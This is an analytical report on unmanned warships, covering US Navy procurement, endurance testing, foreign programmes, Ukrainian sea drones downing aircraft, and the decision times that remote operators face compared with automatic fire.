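Human knowledge of context was the hardest thing to replace. A person may know that a battleship is about to launch chaff, that a jet is still on its way home or that an ally flies drones nearby. Often that person was somewhere else, so the crew had to get the information and act on it in time. Some of that work could be done far from the ship. But *Gettysburg*'s sailors had also seen their IFF system fail repeatedly during the cruise, and could describe the failures in detail to investigators afterwards. They were well placed to warn that the system's failure to identify an aircraft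 as friendly meant little, but nobody passed that warning to the people on watch that night.

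## Which unmanned warships exist, and what do they carry?

Small sea drones have done most of the fighting by unmanned vessels so far, chiefly in Ukraine's war with Russia. Unmanned ships large enough to carry missiles across an ocean are mostly test vessels, plans or recent orders. The US Navy placed its first production order, for 30 vessels, in September 2026. It has published their required range and speed but has said little about what they will carry.

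### Who steers and who fires

The term "unmanned" covers both vessels steered remotely by an operator and vessels steered by their own software. The operator of a Ukrainian Magura boat watches video from its camera and steers over a datalink. A self-navigating vessel receives a route or a task, then picks its own course and keeps clear of other ships under the international collision rules. An optionally crewed vessel also has a bridge and cabins, so people can take it through a canal or a crowded port. On a single voyage, one vessel may be steered at different times by a remote operator, its own software and a crew on board.

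When navies and shipbuilders call a vessel autonomous, they usually mean that it can navigate by itself, which is separate from whether its weapons can fire by themselves. In the US Navy requirements reported in TWZ's *Navy's Drone Ship Plans Get Shaken Up Again*, "fully autonomous operations" means sailing by day and night, in varying weather, while obeying the collision rules. A ship could cross the Pacific this way and still need an operator ashore to approve every shot. Phalanx can fire by itself even when it is aboard a ship that people steer.

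### From *Sea Hunter* to a cancelled competition

The American programme began with *Sea Hunter*, a 40 m trimaran that has been sailing since 2016 and was built for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. In 2018 and 2019 it travelled from San Diego to Hawaii and back without a crew, although people from an escort vessel boarded briefly to check its engines and electrical systems. The Navy acquired a similar vessel, *Seahawk*, in 2021.

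Another Pentagon office started the Overlord project, which converted commercial supply vessels and kept their crew quarters. One of them, *Nomad*, sailed 98% of a 4,421-nautical-mile voyage from the Gulf Coast to California autonomously in 2021. Its sister ship *Ranger* launched an SM-6 missile from a container on its deck the same year. In 2023, four of the Navy's test vessels crossed the Pacific and together sailed more than 46,000 nautical miles.

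The Navy meanwhile planned a much more heavily armed ship, the Large Unmanned Surface Vessel. It was to displace 1,000 to 2,000 tonnes and carry 16 to 32 missile launch cells, compared with 90 or more on a destroyer. It would have served as an extra missile magazine for crewed ships. According to NAVSEA's *US Navy Awards Studies Contracts for Large Unmanned Surface Vessel* (2020), six companies received about $42 million to study designs. The Navy never ordered one of the ships.

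The Navy also planned a separate medium vessel for sensors. Breaking Defense reported that by January 2025, Rear Admiral William Daly, who set requirements for surface ships, wanted a single affordable hull that could carry either missiles or surveillance equipment. That July the Navy merged the two plans into the Modular Attack Surface Craft and asked companies for three versions with different capacities. The Congressional Research Service's *Navy Large Unmanned Surface Vessels (USVs)* (2026) quotes budget documents that put surveillance and targeting first, with weapons to follow.

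The Navy cancelled the new programme in March 2026, after about eight months. Rebecca Gassler, who ran the Navy's purchases of unmanned systems, said companies had already built enough of the technology for the Navy to skip a round of government prototypes and save about a year. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Navy Cancels and Reboots its $2.1 Billion Drone Boat Rapid Procurement Program* reports that the main requirements had hardly changed. The main change is that companies now largely pay for development themselves. Under the new "marketplace", they bring largely developed vessels to the Navy, which tests them at sea before deciding whether to buy or lease them.

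The older vessels have moved closer to ordinary service. *Seahawk* deployed in 2026 with the aircraft carrier *Theodore Roosevelt*'s strike group. The Navy has not disclosed its payload, so outsiders cannot tell whether it was scouting, relaying messages, carrying a weapon or mainly showing that it could keep up with the other ships. A photograph in ExecutiveBiz's *5 Navy MUSV Updates GovCons Can't Afford to Miss* (2026) shows *Sea Hunter* taking part in the RIMPAC exercise off Hawaii in July. Trade publications have also reported that American sea drones struck targets in Iran and rescued aircrew, but these reports are best treated as unconfirmed.

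### The 2026 order

To qualify for the marketplace, a medium vessel had to be able to sail 2,500 nautical miles at 25 knots in waves of up to about 2.4 m, carrying 25 tonnes on deck. It also had to have room for at least two 40-foot shipping containers, refuel at sea, and keep sailing with its radars and radios switched off. The Navy listed the ability to sail a pre-planned route for five days without any datalink as desirable, but did not require it.

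In May the U.S. Navy (2026) chose seven companies for trials at sea: Sea Machines, Leidos, Saronic Technologies, Galliano Marine Services, PacMar Technologies, Birdon and Huntington Ingalls Industries (HII). It promised $15 million to each whose vessel passed. The long test required about 26 hours and more than 360 nautical miles of sailing with a single input from a control station, according to The Vanguard USA's *Navy to buy 30 medium uncrewed surface vessels for $1.2B*. Every company except Birdon met the requirements.

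That test was easier than the headline requirements suggest. The minimum distance and time work out to an average of 14 knots, and 26 hours is about a fifth of the five days the Navy would like a vessel to operate without a datalink. HII's *Romulus* did slightly better, covering 420 nautical miles in 28 hours during a 13-day evaluation, according to a company statement reported in PortNews' *US shipbuilder HII wins Navy order for 10 ROMULUS unmanned vessels*. The results show that several companies can build a vessel that sails itself for a day, but they are little evidence of how one would perform over a month in the western Pacific.

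On 29 September the US Navy ordered ten vessels each from HII, Saronic and Galliano. According to Military Times' *US Navy taps 3 firms to build MUSVs for around $40M* (2026), the average price is $40 million and the first deliveries are due by 30 September 2027, the end of the fiscal year. HII's design is 58 m long and Saronic's is 55 m, about a third the length of a destroyer.

The containers will determine what these vessels can do. Gassler and Trinque's Senate testimony, *Maritime Unmanned Surface Vessels* (2026), lists sensors, communication relays, supplies and weapons as possible contents. The most likely weapon is the Mk 70 launcher, a 40-foot container with four cells that can fire SM-6s or Tomahawk cruise missiles. HII also has mine clearance and defence against drones in mind for *Romulus*, according to The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Navy Takes First Big Unmanned Step, Buying 30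 Production MUSV Hulls*. Gassler said the missions the Navy wanted first were classified.

The Navy's published numbers vary, partly because they cover different years and partly because some describe leases.

| Plan | Vessels | Money | Per vessel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of September 2026 | 30 | $1.2 billion | $40 million |
| Shipbuilding plan, fiscal 2027 to 2031 | 47 | $3.11 billion | $66 million |
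| Leasing plan, by fiscal 2031 | Up to 65 | $4.3 billion | $66 million |

The second row comes from Army Recognition's *U.S. Navy Plans 47 MUSV Drone Ships Through 2031 for Indo-Pacific*, and the third from GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026). The larger sums may include equipment and support that the September price leaves out, so I would not read the gap between $40 million and $66 million as a price rise. The $40 million figure probably understates what the Navy will spend on each working vessel.

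The shipbuilding plan also includes 83 unmanned vessels in a 450-vessel fleet by 2031. Defense One (2026) expected this total to include large undersea drones. However, Collins (2026) reports in *All About the Navy's MUSV* a plan to acquire 36 medium vessels in fiscal 2026, and 36 plus 47 is 83. The Navy may therefore be counting only medium surface vessels. If so, the September order left it six short of its first-year target.

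### Thirty days without a mechanic

On a crewed ship, engineers change clogged filters, tighten leaking joints and restart generators that trip. An unmanned ship has to keep running without these repairs or wait for someone to reach it. Congress worried for years about whether propulsion machinery could survive an ocean crossing without a crew to maintain it, and in December 2025 it rewrote the rules for all medium and large unmanned surface vessels.

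Every contract must now include a demonstration of the main propulsion system or the electrical system, lasting at least 720 continuous hours (30 days) without any repair or maintenance. The Navy cannot accept a vessel until it certifies that the demonstration has succeeded, and until then it can pay most companies no more than 80% of the price. The law applies to any "contract or other agreement", so it should cover the September orders, even though the Navy used a special type of agreement for them.

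The law's terms could make the test easier to pass. The test can take place on land, where machinery isn't exposed to the rolling and salt spray of an ocean voyage. The law also requires a demonstration on "any of" the two systems, which a company could read as permission to test only one.

Even a strict test gives limited assurance. Suppose breakdowns happen at random, *M* hours apart on average. The chance of running for 720 hours without one is then:

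*P* = *e*<sup>−720/*M*</sup>

Machinery that breaks down every 720 hours on average would pass the 30-day test 37% of the time. To have a 95% chance of passing, it would have to average about 14,000 hours, or 19 months, between breakdowns. A single pass shows with 95% confidence only that the average is longer than 240 hours, because machinery with that average would still pass one time in 20. If ten vessels each ran for 720 hours without a breakdown, that figure would rise to 2,400 hours. The test will therefore reject very poor machinery, but the Navy will learn how reliable a good design is only by running many vessels for a long time.

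Carrying spare machinery helps more than trying to perfect each machine. If a vessel has two independent engines and each breaks down every 2,000 hours on average, each has a 70% chance of lasting 30 days, but there is a 91% chance that at least one will. The vessel can return slowly to port on that engine. These odds don't hold if both engines draw on the same contaminated fuel, which may be why the law includes the fuel and lubricating-oil systems in its definition of propulsion.

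### Why Congress wanted no crew option

The same law barred the Navy from ordering the first Modular Attack Surface Craft until the Navy certified that they would be "purpose-built unmanned vessels" without support systems for people. According to Defense-Aerospace's *Congress Wants Navy Drone Ships Built With No Crew Option*, the clause targeted designs that keep those systems even if the vessel would usually sail under remote control. *Ranger* and several other Navy test vessels could sail with or without a crew, according to TWZ's *Crew Optional Designs Could Be Barred By Law*.

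The clause is unexplained, but the obvious reason for it is cost. Cabins, toilets, ventilation, fire escapes and a bridge take up space and add to the price of every vessel, even if nobody uses them. If a ship has crew quarters, the Navy may also be tempted to keep people on board whenever the software causes trouble, and then it pays for both the software and the sailors. However, a bridge is useful in a canal, in a port that doesn't admit unmanned ships or during early trials. *Nomad*, for example, had people at the controls for the Panama Canal.

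Three months after the clause became law, the Navy cancelled the programme it named. The ban's wording doesn't cover the medium vessels ordered since, so their builders may be free to include a crew option. The 720-hour rule still applies because it names no particular programme.

DARPA's *Defiant*, a 55 m, 240-tonne test ship launched in 2025, has no provision for anyone to be on board at sea. Its designers did not need corridors, headroom or a galley, so they could use a simpler hull and package the machinery more tightly. DARPA aimed for it to operate for up to a year without maintenance at sea, about twelve times as long as the run Congress requires. It planned to do this largely by including enough spare equipment for the ship to keep going if some of it failed. The Navy was due to take over the project in fiscal 2026.

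### Other navies

Ukraine has the most combat experience with unmanned vessels, but its boats are much smaller than the American ones and mostly carry explosives straight into their targets. Its security service operates the Sea Baby, which struck the bridge to Crimea in July 2023. In October 2025 the service showed a version that it said could travel 1,500 km with a payload of up to two tonnes. These boats don't need to run for 30 days, because the Black Sea is small and a successful attack usually destroys the boat.

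| Country | Vessel | Status | What it carries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | Magura and Sea Baby boats | In service | Explosives, and on some versions rockets, guns or missiles |
| Turkey | *Marlin*, a 15 m boat | In service | Electronic-warfare equipment, with room for weapons |
| Turkey | ULAQ, an 11 m boat | On trial, first missile firing in 2021 | Short-range guided missiles |
| China | JARI-USV-A, about 58 m | On trial | Missile launchers and a helicopter deck, according to its builder |
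| United Kingdom | Mine-hunting boats | In service | Sonar and mine-disposal equipment |
| United Kingdom | Escorts to sail with crewed warships | Planned | Not settled |
| Netherlands | Two support ships with small crews | Planned, on order | Containers of missiles for use with frigates |
| Australia | Six large optionally crewed ships | Planned | 32 missile launch cells each |
| South Korea | Two reconnaissance boats | Planned, due in 2027 | Surveillance sensors and a light gun |

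China's JARI-USV-A is the closest foreign counterpart to the new American vessels. Its state-owned builder displayed it at the Zhuhai air show in November 2024 and advertised a speed of more than 40 knots and a range of 4,000 nautical miles, but the Chinese navy has published little about how the ship performs, what weapons it fires or who would approve firing them.

Australia and the Netherlands both wanted more missiles at sea without more large crews. Australia announced in February 2024 that its six ships would follow the American Large Unmanned Surface Vessel, but the US Navy later dropped that design, leaving Australia without a model. Australia also expected to put people on board, at least at first. The Dutch ships will carry at least eight people each and rely on a nearby frigate to find and assign targets for their missiles. They are therefore crewed ships that give a frigate more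 missiles to call on at low cost.

In September 2025 the head of the Royal Navy, General Sir Gwyn Jenkins, said he wanted the first unmanned escorts sailing beside British warships within two years. South Korea has begun with smaller reconnaissance boats and hopes to move on to combat vessels.

### What a destroyer's price would buy

The arguments for buying unmanned ships are that they cost less, can be bought in larger numbers and have no crew to lose. A US destroyer costs over $2 billion and has about 96 launch cells. A medium unmanned vessel carrying two Mk 70 launchers has eight cells, so twelve of these vessels would match the destroyer. At $40 million each, the twelve hulls would cost $480 million. A single hit could put all 96 cells out of action on the destroyer, but only eight if the cells were spread across the twelve vessels.

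The comparison depends on weight. If the 25-tonne limit allows only one loaded launcher per vessel, the Navy needs 24 vessels. They would cost about $1.6 billion without launchers, at the $66 million per vessel in the Navy's longer-term plans. The destroyer also has a powerful radar, sonar, helicopters and a crew who can put out fires, so the medium vessels are a cheaper way to carry missiles only if something else finds the targets.

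Spreading missiles over many hulls doesn't by itself force an enemy to use more weapons. In Hughes's salvo model, twelve accurate missiles would disable twelve undefended vessels if one hit is enough for each, but would not damage a destroyer able to intercept all twelve. The unmanned vessels have to gain their advantage by being hard to find, staying under a destroyer's protection or looking so alike that the enemy wastes missiles on vessels carrying only spare parts. TWZ similarly points out that interchangeable containers complicate an opponent's choice of targets.

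The strongest reason to buy unmanned vessels may be that a navy can risk losing them. Gassler and Trinque compare them to the Navy's Scouting Force of a century ago, whose ships searched ahead of the main fleet. A commander who would hesitate to send 300 sailors close to an enemy coast might send a $40 million unmanned vessel. Gassler and Trinque want unmanned vessels to take greater risks while crewed warships keep command and handle the most demanding missions.

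An enemy may also be more willing to attack or seize an uncrewed vessel. In 2022 Iranian forces seized several small, unarmed American sea drones and later returned them. They would have been very unlikely to try this with a destroyer. The Congressional Research Service lists miscalculation and escalation at sea among the questions Congress should ask about the larger unmanned vessels.

### Range, datalinks and changing plans

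Guam is about 3,300 nautical miles from Hawaii. At 25 knots, a vessel that only just met the Navy's range requirement would run out of fuel well before getting there. The fuel a ship burns per mile falls roughly with the square of its speed, so at 15 knots the same vessel might go nearly 7,000 nautical miles. But it would then take about nine days to reach Guam and could not keep up with a fast-moving carrier group.

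Refuelling at sea would solve this, but sailors on both ships normally have to handle the hose. The Navy's second phase of testing drops the high-speed and refuelling requirements. Christopher Miller, who replaced Gassler, told reporters he wanted healthier competition among suppliers. Dropping the requirements seems sensible for vessels that will patrol one area or carry supplies, but vessels built to the looser standard will be less able to accompany the fleet.

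The House of Representatives has tried to settle some of the other doubts by law. Defense One's *House lawmakers want the Navy to deploy drone boats faster* (2026) describes a provision that would make the Navy certify that its unmanned vessels can operate when communications or satellite navigation are jammed. The bill the House passed would also bar the Navy from accepting a vessel until it has worked out how to use it for at least one combat function, such as maritime strike or reconnaissance. ExecutiveBiz reported in August that the Senate's version contained neither provision.

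GAO's *Robotic Autonomous Systems* (2026) concluded that several decades of Navy research had produced few unmanned systems that reached regular procurement, and blamed changes of leadership and priorities. The Navy dismissed Gassler on 5 August, about eight months after she took the job and less than two months before the first big order. Saildrone and Blue Water Autonomy sued after the Navy left them out of the sea trials. In October a court ordered the Navy to reconsider Saildrone's exclusion, according to The Maritime Executive's *Prototype Warfare* (2026).

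*Prototype Warfare* argues that the Navy should send test vessels out repeatedly with destroyers, supply ships and Marines, because a long solo voyage can show that the engineering works, but commanders don't learn from it what to do with the vessel when communications fail. I find this persuasive, and a 26-hour test with one command is a poor substitute. On the present schedule, the Navy may not learn these lessons until after the vessels are delivered. GAO reports that the programme's cybersecurity plans were still in draft and that officials expected to approve them by January 2028. The first vessels are due at least three months before that date.

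## Can an unmanned ship shoot down aircraft, missiles and drones?

Sea drones have brought down aircraft and attack drones in Ukraine's war with Russia. As far as public accounts show, remote operators chose the targets. Stopping an anti-ship missile is much harder, and there is no public record of an unmanned vessel doing so in combat. The US Navy's Self-Defense Test Ship has done it in trials. In at least one set of trials, the ship's computer selected and engaged the missiles without an operator's order for each shot.

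### Trials on an empty destroyer

In 1983 a target drone struck the frigate *Antrim* during a test of the ship's self-defence weapons and killed a civilian instructor. The Navy put its first remotely controlled test ship into service the same year, according to DOT&E's *Test and Evaluation Resources*. The Navy's safety rules now prevent realistic short-range tests on crewed ships. At the time of the *Chancellorsville* accident in 2013, a supersonic target had to pass at least 2.5 nautical miles (4.6 km) to one side of a crewed ship. Phalanx opens fire at about 3.6 km, so such a target would have stayed out of its range.

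The current test ship is the former destroyer *Paul F. Foster*, which is 172 m long. Breaking Defense reports that a crew takes it out to the test area and gets off before the shooting starts. Staff ashore at Port Hueneme, California, then steer the ship and run its combat system over a combined radio and fibre-optic link, according to NAVSEA's *Test and Evaluation Aboard the Test Ship*. The target for the incoming weapons is a barge that the ship tows 46 m behind it, writes Almeida (2010), who once served on board, in *USS Paul F. Foster (DD 964)*. The ship's defences therefore face almost the same problem as if the ship were the target, but a missile that gets through is more likely to hit the barge.

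These trials show that a ship can go through the whole engagement loop with nobody on board. An earlier test ship went further by defending itself against supersonic targets in fully automatic mode, according to a 2001 account by Prengaman and colleagues. People had switched the system on and knew what was coming, but the computer chose what to fire at and when. NAVSEA does not say whether *Paul F. Foster* has fired this way or whether staff ashore ordered each shot.

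The trials also reveal faults. DOT&E wrote that a decade of using the test ship had shown "clearly and repeatedly" that the Navy could not find and fix them without it. Some problems arise only at close range. Debris from one destroyed missile can clutter the radar picture while the next is arriving, and several missiles may approach one behind another on the same bearing. The ship then has only seconds to determine which missiles it has already stopped.

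A trial cannot reproduce the uncertainty of a real patrol. The planners choose the number of targets and their flight paths, and they have to keep other traffic off the range, so the computer does not have to distinguish a missile from an airliner or a returning friendly jet, which was the difficulty on *Vincennes* and *Gettysburg*. The trials also show little about endurance, since technicians can work on the ship in port and a crew is on board until shortly before the shooting. Janes reports that the ship's latest overhaul took 14 months. A medium unmanned vessel would have to keep its radar working for weeks without technicians or a crew.

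*Paul F. Foster* displaces about 8,000 tons, more than 30 times as much as DARPA's *Defiant*, so it has far more room for generators and weapons than the vessels the Navy is buying. But it does not carry Aegis. DOT&E wanted a test ship with Aegis and put the cost at about $284 million. The Navy could have recovered $228 million by later moving the equipment to a new destroyer.

### One missile from *Ranger*

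The Overlord ship *Ranger* fired an SM-6, probably in late 2020, according to Scott's *SCO fires SM-6 from LUSV prototype*. People often date the launch to 2021 because the Pentagon released a video of it that September. A container on the aft deck opened, four launch cells rose upright, and one missile launched. TWZ's *Navy Unveils Truck-Mounted SM-6 Missile Launcher In European Test* links the launcher to the Mk 70, which the Navy's new medium vessels will probably carry.

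*Ranger* did not find the target itself; Scott reports that the targeting data came from a third party. The Pentagon has not named that party or disclosed who gave the order to fire or which datalink carried the order. Popular Science's *The US Navy launched a missile from a ghost ship. Wait, what?* describes the launcher moving "at a remote signal", which is plausible but may be only the writer's reading of the video.

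Inside Defense reports that the missile intercepted a target. That wording suggests an airborne target, but an SM-6 can also attack ships, and the Pentagon's announcement did not identify the target. The launch shows that a 59 m converted supply vessel can fire a large interceptor using a radar other than its own. One shot at one target does not show how the arrangement would cope with a raid.

### Helicopters and jets over the Black Sea

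Russia used helicopters to hunt Ukraine's explosive sea drones, and Ukraine responded by putting air-to-air missiles on some of its Magura boats. These missiles home on the heat of an aircraft's engines, so the boat does not need a radar to guide them. The operator finds the aircraft with a camera, brings it into the missile's view and fires.

On 31 December 2024, Ukrainian military intelligence said that a Magura V5 unmanned boat had destroyed one Russian Mi-8 helicopter and damaged another near Cape Tarkhankut in Crimea (Rozouvan, *Ukraine says Magura V5 USV downed Russian Mi-8 helicopter with adapted AAM*). The agency soon raised its claim to two destroyed and a third damaged (Ukrainska Pravda, *Double kill*, 2025). The commander of Group 13, the unit that runs the boats, said the hunt was planned and that the boat's operator targeted the first helicopter (Kyiv Post, 2025).

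The intelligence agency published video from the boat's targeting system showing a helicopter (reproduced in The Aviationist, 2024). It also released what it said was an intercepted radio call, in which a pilot reports a launch from the water, a nearby explosion and failing systems (quoted in NV, 2024). This is good evidence that a missile damaged a helicopter, but the pilot was still able to talk, so the call may have come from the helicopter that returned.

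Later Ukrainian tallies don't quite match. Interfax-Ukraine's *Magura naval drones destroy at least six enemy jets, helicopters* reports a ceremony at which the agency claimed four helicopters, while Group 13's commander counted two destroyed and one hit. The commander also said the boat was a Magura V6, not a V5. The claim of at least one hit is credible, but the evidence that two helicopters were destroyed comes from Ukraine, the side that fired.

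The evidence is stronger for one of the two Su-30 fighter jets that Ukraine says it shot down near Novorossiysk on 2 May 2025. Kyiv Independent's *Ukrainian sea drone downs Russian fighter jet in 'world-first' strike, intelligence says* (2025) reports that Ukraine's military intelligence agency at first announced one jet and published video from the boat. TWZ's *Two Russian Su-30 Flankers Downed By AIM-9s Fired From Drone Boats* (2025) reports that the agency's head, Kyrylo Budanov, then said there had been two. He said three Magura V7 boats took part and two fired. A Russian military commentator, Vladislav Shurygin, conceded the loss of one jet and said civilian sailors had rescued both crew members.

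There is no video of the second engagement. Varenikova (2025), in *Ukraine Says It Has Stepped Up Its Drone Game, Again*, cites both the agency and independent analysts for the figure of two jets, but does not explain the analysts' evidence. Russia had acknowledged neither loss when the article appeared in June 2025. The loss of one jet is therefore close to certain, while the loss of the second is plausible.

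Operators control the Magura V7 over an encrypted satellite link and watch through several cameras, one of them on a stabilised turret, according to TWZ's *Our Best Look Yet At Ukraine's AIM-9 Sidewinder-Toting Magura-7 Drone Boat*. The missiles sit on rails that tilt upwards but do not appear to turn sideways, so the operator has to point the whole boat towards the aircraft. TWZ assumed an older Sidewinder missile with a narrow field of view and thought hitting a jet this way from a boat in waves might take some luck. UNITED24 Media's *Ukrainian Magura V7 Drones Used AIM-9X Missiles to Destroy Russian Su-30 Jet* (2025) reports that Budanov later said the boats carried the AIM-9X. That version can lock on to targets much farther to the side, which makes the shot easier.

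The operators also had some control over the timing, which a ship defending itself against a missile does not have. One operator told reporters that the missile boats had sailed with a larger swarm of sea drones and could wait for days to ambush an aircraft, and Shurygin wrote that the Ukrainians had lured the jet out.

### Interceptor drones against Shaheds

Sea drones have since launched interceptor drones against Shahed-type attack drones. Ukraine announced the first success on 19 April 2026 and published footage of it, according to Breaking Defense's *In a first, Ukraine's drone force launches interceptor drone from USV* (2026). The interceptor was a Sting, made by the Ukrainian company Wild Hornets. An operator from the 412th Nemesis Brigade piloted it, according to Rozouvan's *Wild Hornets' Sting interceptors integrated with MAGURA V11* (2026).

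Other units now use the method. *Ukrainian Navy personnel launch STING interceptor from Sargan 3000 naval drone* reports that the navy destroyed a Shahed with a Sting launched from a different type of boat. Wild Hornets says military intelligence has launched Stings from Magura boats for "a long time". Nobody has published a count of these interceptions, but in April 2026 they can only have been a tiny share of the total. Myronyshena reports in *Ukraine carries out first-ever interception of Shahed using naval drone platform* that Ukraine's drone commander, Robert Brovdi, said on the day of the first announcement that drone units had destroyed 671 Shaheds and similar weapons since the start of the month.

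The pilot can be hundreds of kilometres from the boat. LB.ua's *MAGURA Sea Drone Fitted With STING Interceptor UAVs* (2026) describes the communications system that Wild Hornets adapted for this. Its antenna covers every direction, so it needs no mechanism to keep it pointed at the interceptor while the boat turns. The public descriptions don't explain how the pilot first learns where the Shahed is. A radar on land could provide its position, since Ukraine already tracks Shaheds over the coast.

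A Shahed flying at 50 m/s takes nearly seven minutes to cover 20 km, which gives a person time to launch and steer an interceptor. An anti-ship missile flies at least six times as fast, so this method would not work against one.

| Case | Who chose the target | Who ordered the shot | Link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier US test ship, supersonic targets | The ship's computer | Nobody for each shot, since people had switched on automatic mode | Remote control, details not published |
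| *Ranger*, about 2020 | Not disclosed, but a third party supplied targeting data | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Magura against Mi-8s, 2024 | The boat's operator | Group 13, individual not named | Remote control, type not disclosed |
| Magura V7 against Su-30s, 2025 | Group 13 | Group 13, individual not named | Encrypted satellite link |
| Sting against a Shahed, April 2026 | Not disclosed, but an operator flew the interceptor | Not disclosed | Remote piloting, details not published |

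### Firing on another ship's radar

*Ranger* is a magazine ship, an unmanned vessel that carries missiles for others to use. The Congressional Research Service describes such vessels operating alongside crewed warships. A destroyer's radar would track an incoming missile, and its crew or doctrine statements would determine whether to engage. The destroyer would then send the unmanned vessel the launch order and the target's position over a datalink. An SM-6 has its own radar for the last part of its flight, so the unmanned vessel would not have to guide it. TWZ's *Video of Ghost Fleet Ship Firing an SM-6 Missile* suggests that fighters, radar aircraft and satellites could also supply the target's position.

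This design avoids most of the engineering difficulties, because the unmanned vessel needs only a launcher, a datalink and enough power to run them. A crew at sea also still chooses whether to fire by manual order or automatically. The crew would still have to prepare the vessel in advance. *Ranger*'s launch cells had to rise before they could fire, so in a missile attack they would need to be upright already.

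An unmanned magazine ship is poorly placed to defend itself if it sails far from the ship that finds its targets. Suppose it is 20 km from the destroyer in the earlier example, which first detects a sea-skimming missile about 28 km away. If the missile approaches from the far side of the magazine ship, it is only about 8 km from that ship when the destroyer detects it. A subsonic missile would cover this distance in about 25 seconds. A supersonic one at 900 m/s would need less than nine, too short for even an automatic shot under the earlier assumptions about tracking and interceptor flight. The magazine ship would have to stay closer to the destroyer or depend on a radar aircraft overhead.

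Ukraine's boats fall between a magazine ship and one that defends itself. They carry their own cameras and weapons, but other units may find the target. In September 2026, Ukraine's navy said a Sargan-3000 boat had used a remotely operated machine gun to destroy a Russian sea drone that Ukrainian military intelligence had detected. The Kyiv Independent could not verify the claim (*'First-ever battle'*, 2026).

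### Sensors and weapons on a small hull

A self-defending ship has to detect the threat itself, and companies already sell equipment for this. In April 2026 the American company Leonardo DRS displayed a counter-drone package at a trade show on Sea Machines' Stormrunner, an unmanned boat only 8 m long. The package combines a radar, daylight and infrared cameras, and software that merges their data, according to Taylor (2026), in *Counter-UAS system for autonomous surface vessels unveiled by Leonardo DRS at Sea-Air-Space*. The company says the package can detect, track, identify and defeat drones, but it announced no interceptions and did not explain whether an operator would have to approve each shot.

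BlackSea Technologies offers larger boats. Its partners supply a radar, cameras, a gun and a missile launcher for the Chaser, according to Marine Technology News' *Unmanned Vessels Proliferate in today's "Hybrid Navy Extravaganza"* (2026). BlackSea's 13 m Comet can carry 4.5 tonnes, including fuel, and the company lists defence against drones among the boat's missions.

On boats this small, the radar is close to the water. The next table applies the earlier horizon formula to a missile flying at 5 m, with assumed antenna heights for a small boat, a medium unmanned vessel and a destroyer. The last column subtracts the same time as before for tracking, interceptor flight and the last 2 km.

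| Antenna height | Missile first detected at | Time to impact at 300 m/s | Time to impact at 900 m/s | Left to decide on one shot at 900 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 m | 16 km | 55 s | 18 s | 9 s |
| 10 m | 22 km | 74 s | 25 s | 15 s |
| 20 m | 28 km | 92 s | 31 s | 21 s |

On the medium vessel, a typical 15-second manual decision would leave just enough time for one shot at a supersonic missile, if the datalink added no delay. On the small boat, even one shot would have to be automatic. The argument for automatic fire is therefore strongest for vessels with nobody on board to supervise it. Radar height matters less against a Shahed flying at 100 m, which would be above the small boat's horizon at 48 km. A small radar would probably lack the power to detect it at that distance.

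The companies' announcements give no figures for power or cooling, but Phalanx can serve as a rough guide. It draws 18 kW while searching, or about 3,000 kWh over a week. To supply that, a diesel generator would burn roughly 750 litres of fuel weighing about 640 kg, which is nearly the Magura V7's entire payload of 650 kg. A medium vessel that can carry 25 tonnes on deck could easily carry enough fuel to run the same radar for 30 days, which would weigh under three tonnes. Small boats will have to use weaker radars, switch them on only when warned by others, or rely on cameras.

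Cooling may be a bigger problem on a long voyage, because almost all the power a radar draws ends up as heat. A sailor on a destroyer would clear a clogged cooling filter, but on an unmanned ship it could leave the radar off for the rest of the voyage. The 30-day test that Congress requires covers the propulsion or electrical system, not the cooling of a radar or weapon, so a vessel could pass it and still lose its defences in the first week of a voyage.

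The boat's movement also disturbs its aim. If a roll throws a gun off by one degree, its rounds pass 17 m from a target 1,000 m away. Guided interceptors need less precise aim at launch because they correct their course in flight. Gyroscopes can correct for much of the boat's movement. They steady one of the Magura V7's cameras, but TWZ does not say whether they also steady the machine gun on one version. The V7 can hold its cruising speed only in waves of up to about a metre. The US Navy wanted its medium vessels to manage 25 knots in waves more than twice as high.

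Reloading is the hardest job to do without people. A Phalanx gun empties after about 21 seconds of fire, and an unmanned ship would have nobody on board to refill it. The new Magura MV11, a 12 m boat, carries 18 Stings in individual launch boxes, according to Covert Shores' *Magura MV11 USV*. *Ukraine's Newest USV Is A Super Sized Mothership Packed With Anti-Drone Interceptors* (Trevithick, 2026) describes it as a floating counter-drone battery that can operate for days. If each Shahed took two Stings, the boat could stop nine before it had to return for more. A medium vessel with two Mk 70 launchers has eight missiles, enough for four targets at two each.

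## What changes when the operator is no longer on board?

An unmanned escort might sail a few kilometres from a crewed destroyer, on the side where an attack is most likely, with eight interceptors and a radar 20 m above the water. A missile flying at 900 m/s would come over the horizon 28 km away, about 31 seconds from impact. By the earlier calculation, someone would have 21.2 of those seconds to order a single shot. On a crewed ship, that person would be in the combat information centre, but the escort's operator may be on the destroyer or in an office on another continent.

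### Half a second by satellite

Distance alone costs the operator very little time. A geostationary satellite stays above one point on the equator by orbiting at a height of about 35,800 km. The radar picture has to travel up to the satellite and down to the operator at the speed of light:

one-way delay ≈ (2 × 35,800 km) ÷ 300,000 km/s ≈ 0.24 s

The order to fire follows the same route back, so the round trip takes 0.48 seconds, or 0.56 if the satellite is low in the sky at both ends. Encryption and video processing add a little, and an operator on the far side of the world may need a second satellite, which doubles the delay. SpaceX's Starlink satellites orbit at only about 550 km, which cuts the travel time to hundredths of a second.

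The missile covers 450 m in half a second, which rarely changes the outcome. The operator's attention matters much more. The table is based on the 15 seconds that the engineers of the Ship Self-Defense System allowed for a typical manual decision, and on an assumed five seconds for an operator to turn from one ship's display to another's.

| Who decides | Seconds to spare |
|---|---|
| An operator on board | 6.2 |
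| A remote operator already watching this ship | 5.7 |
| A remote operator who has to turn from another ship | 0.7 |
| A remote operator who first has to decide for another ship | −14.3 |

Five seconds may be optimistic for someone who has watched an empty sea all night. The US Navy also has good reasons to give each operator more ships. MarineLink's *When it Comes to Autonomous Boats* says that in the past each unmanned system needed many operators, and that everyone who goes to sea to run one needs a bunk, meals and administrative support. Much of the saving comes from having one person watch several vessels. But if that person must approve every shot, they cannot keep up when two vessels are attacked at once.

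Letting the escort fire by itself while a remote operator supervises fits the available time better. If the escort launches four seconds after detection, the interceptor and the missile close at 1,500 m/s and meet 16 seconds later, about 9.6 km away. An operator who was already watching could take 15 seconds to decide that the shot was a mistake and still destroy the interceptor in flight, if it accepts a self-destruct command.

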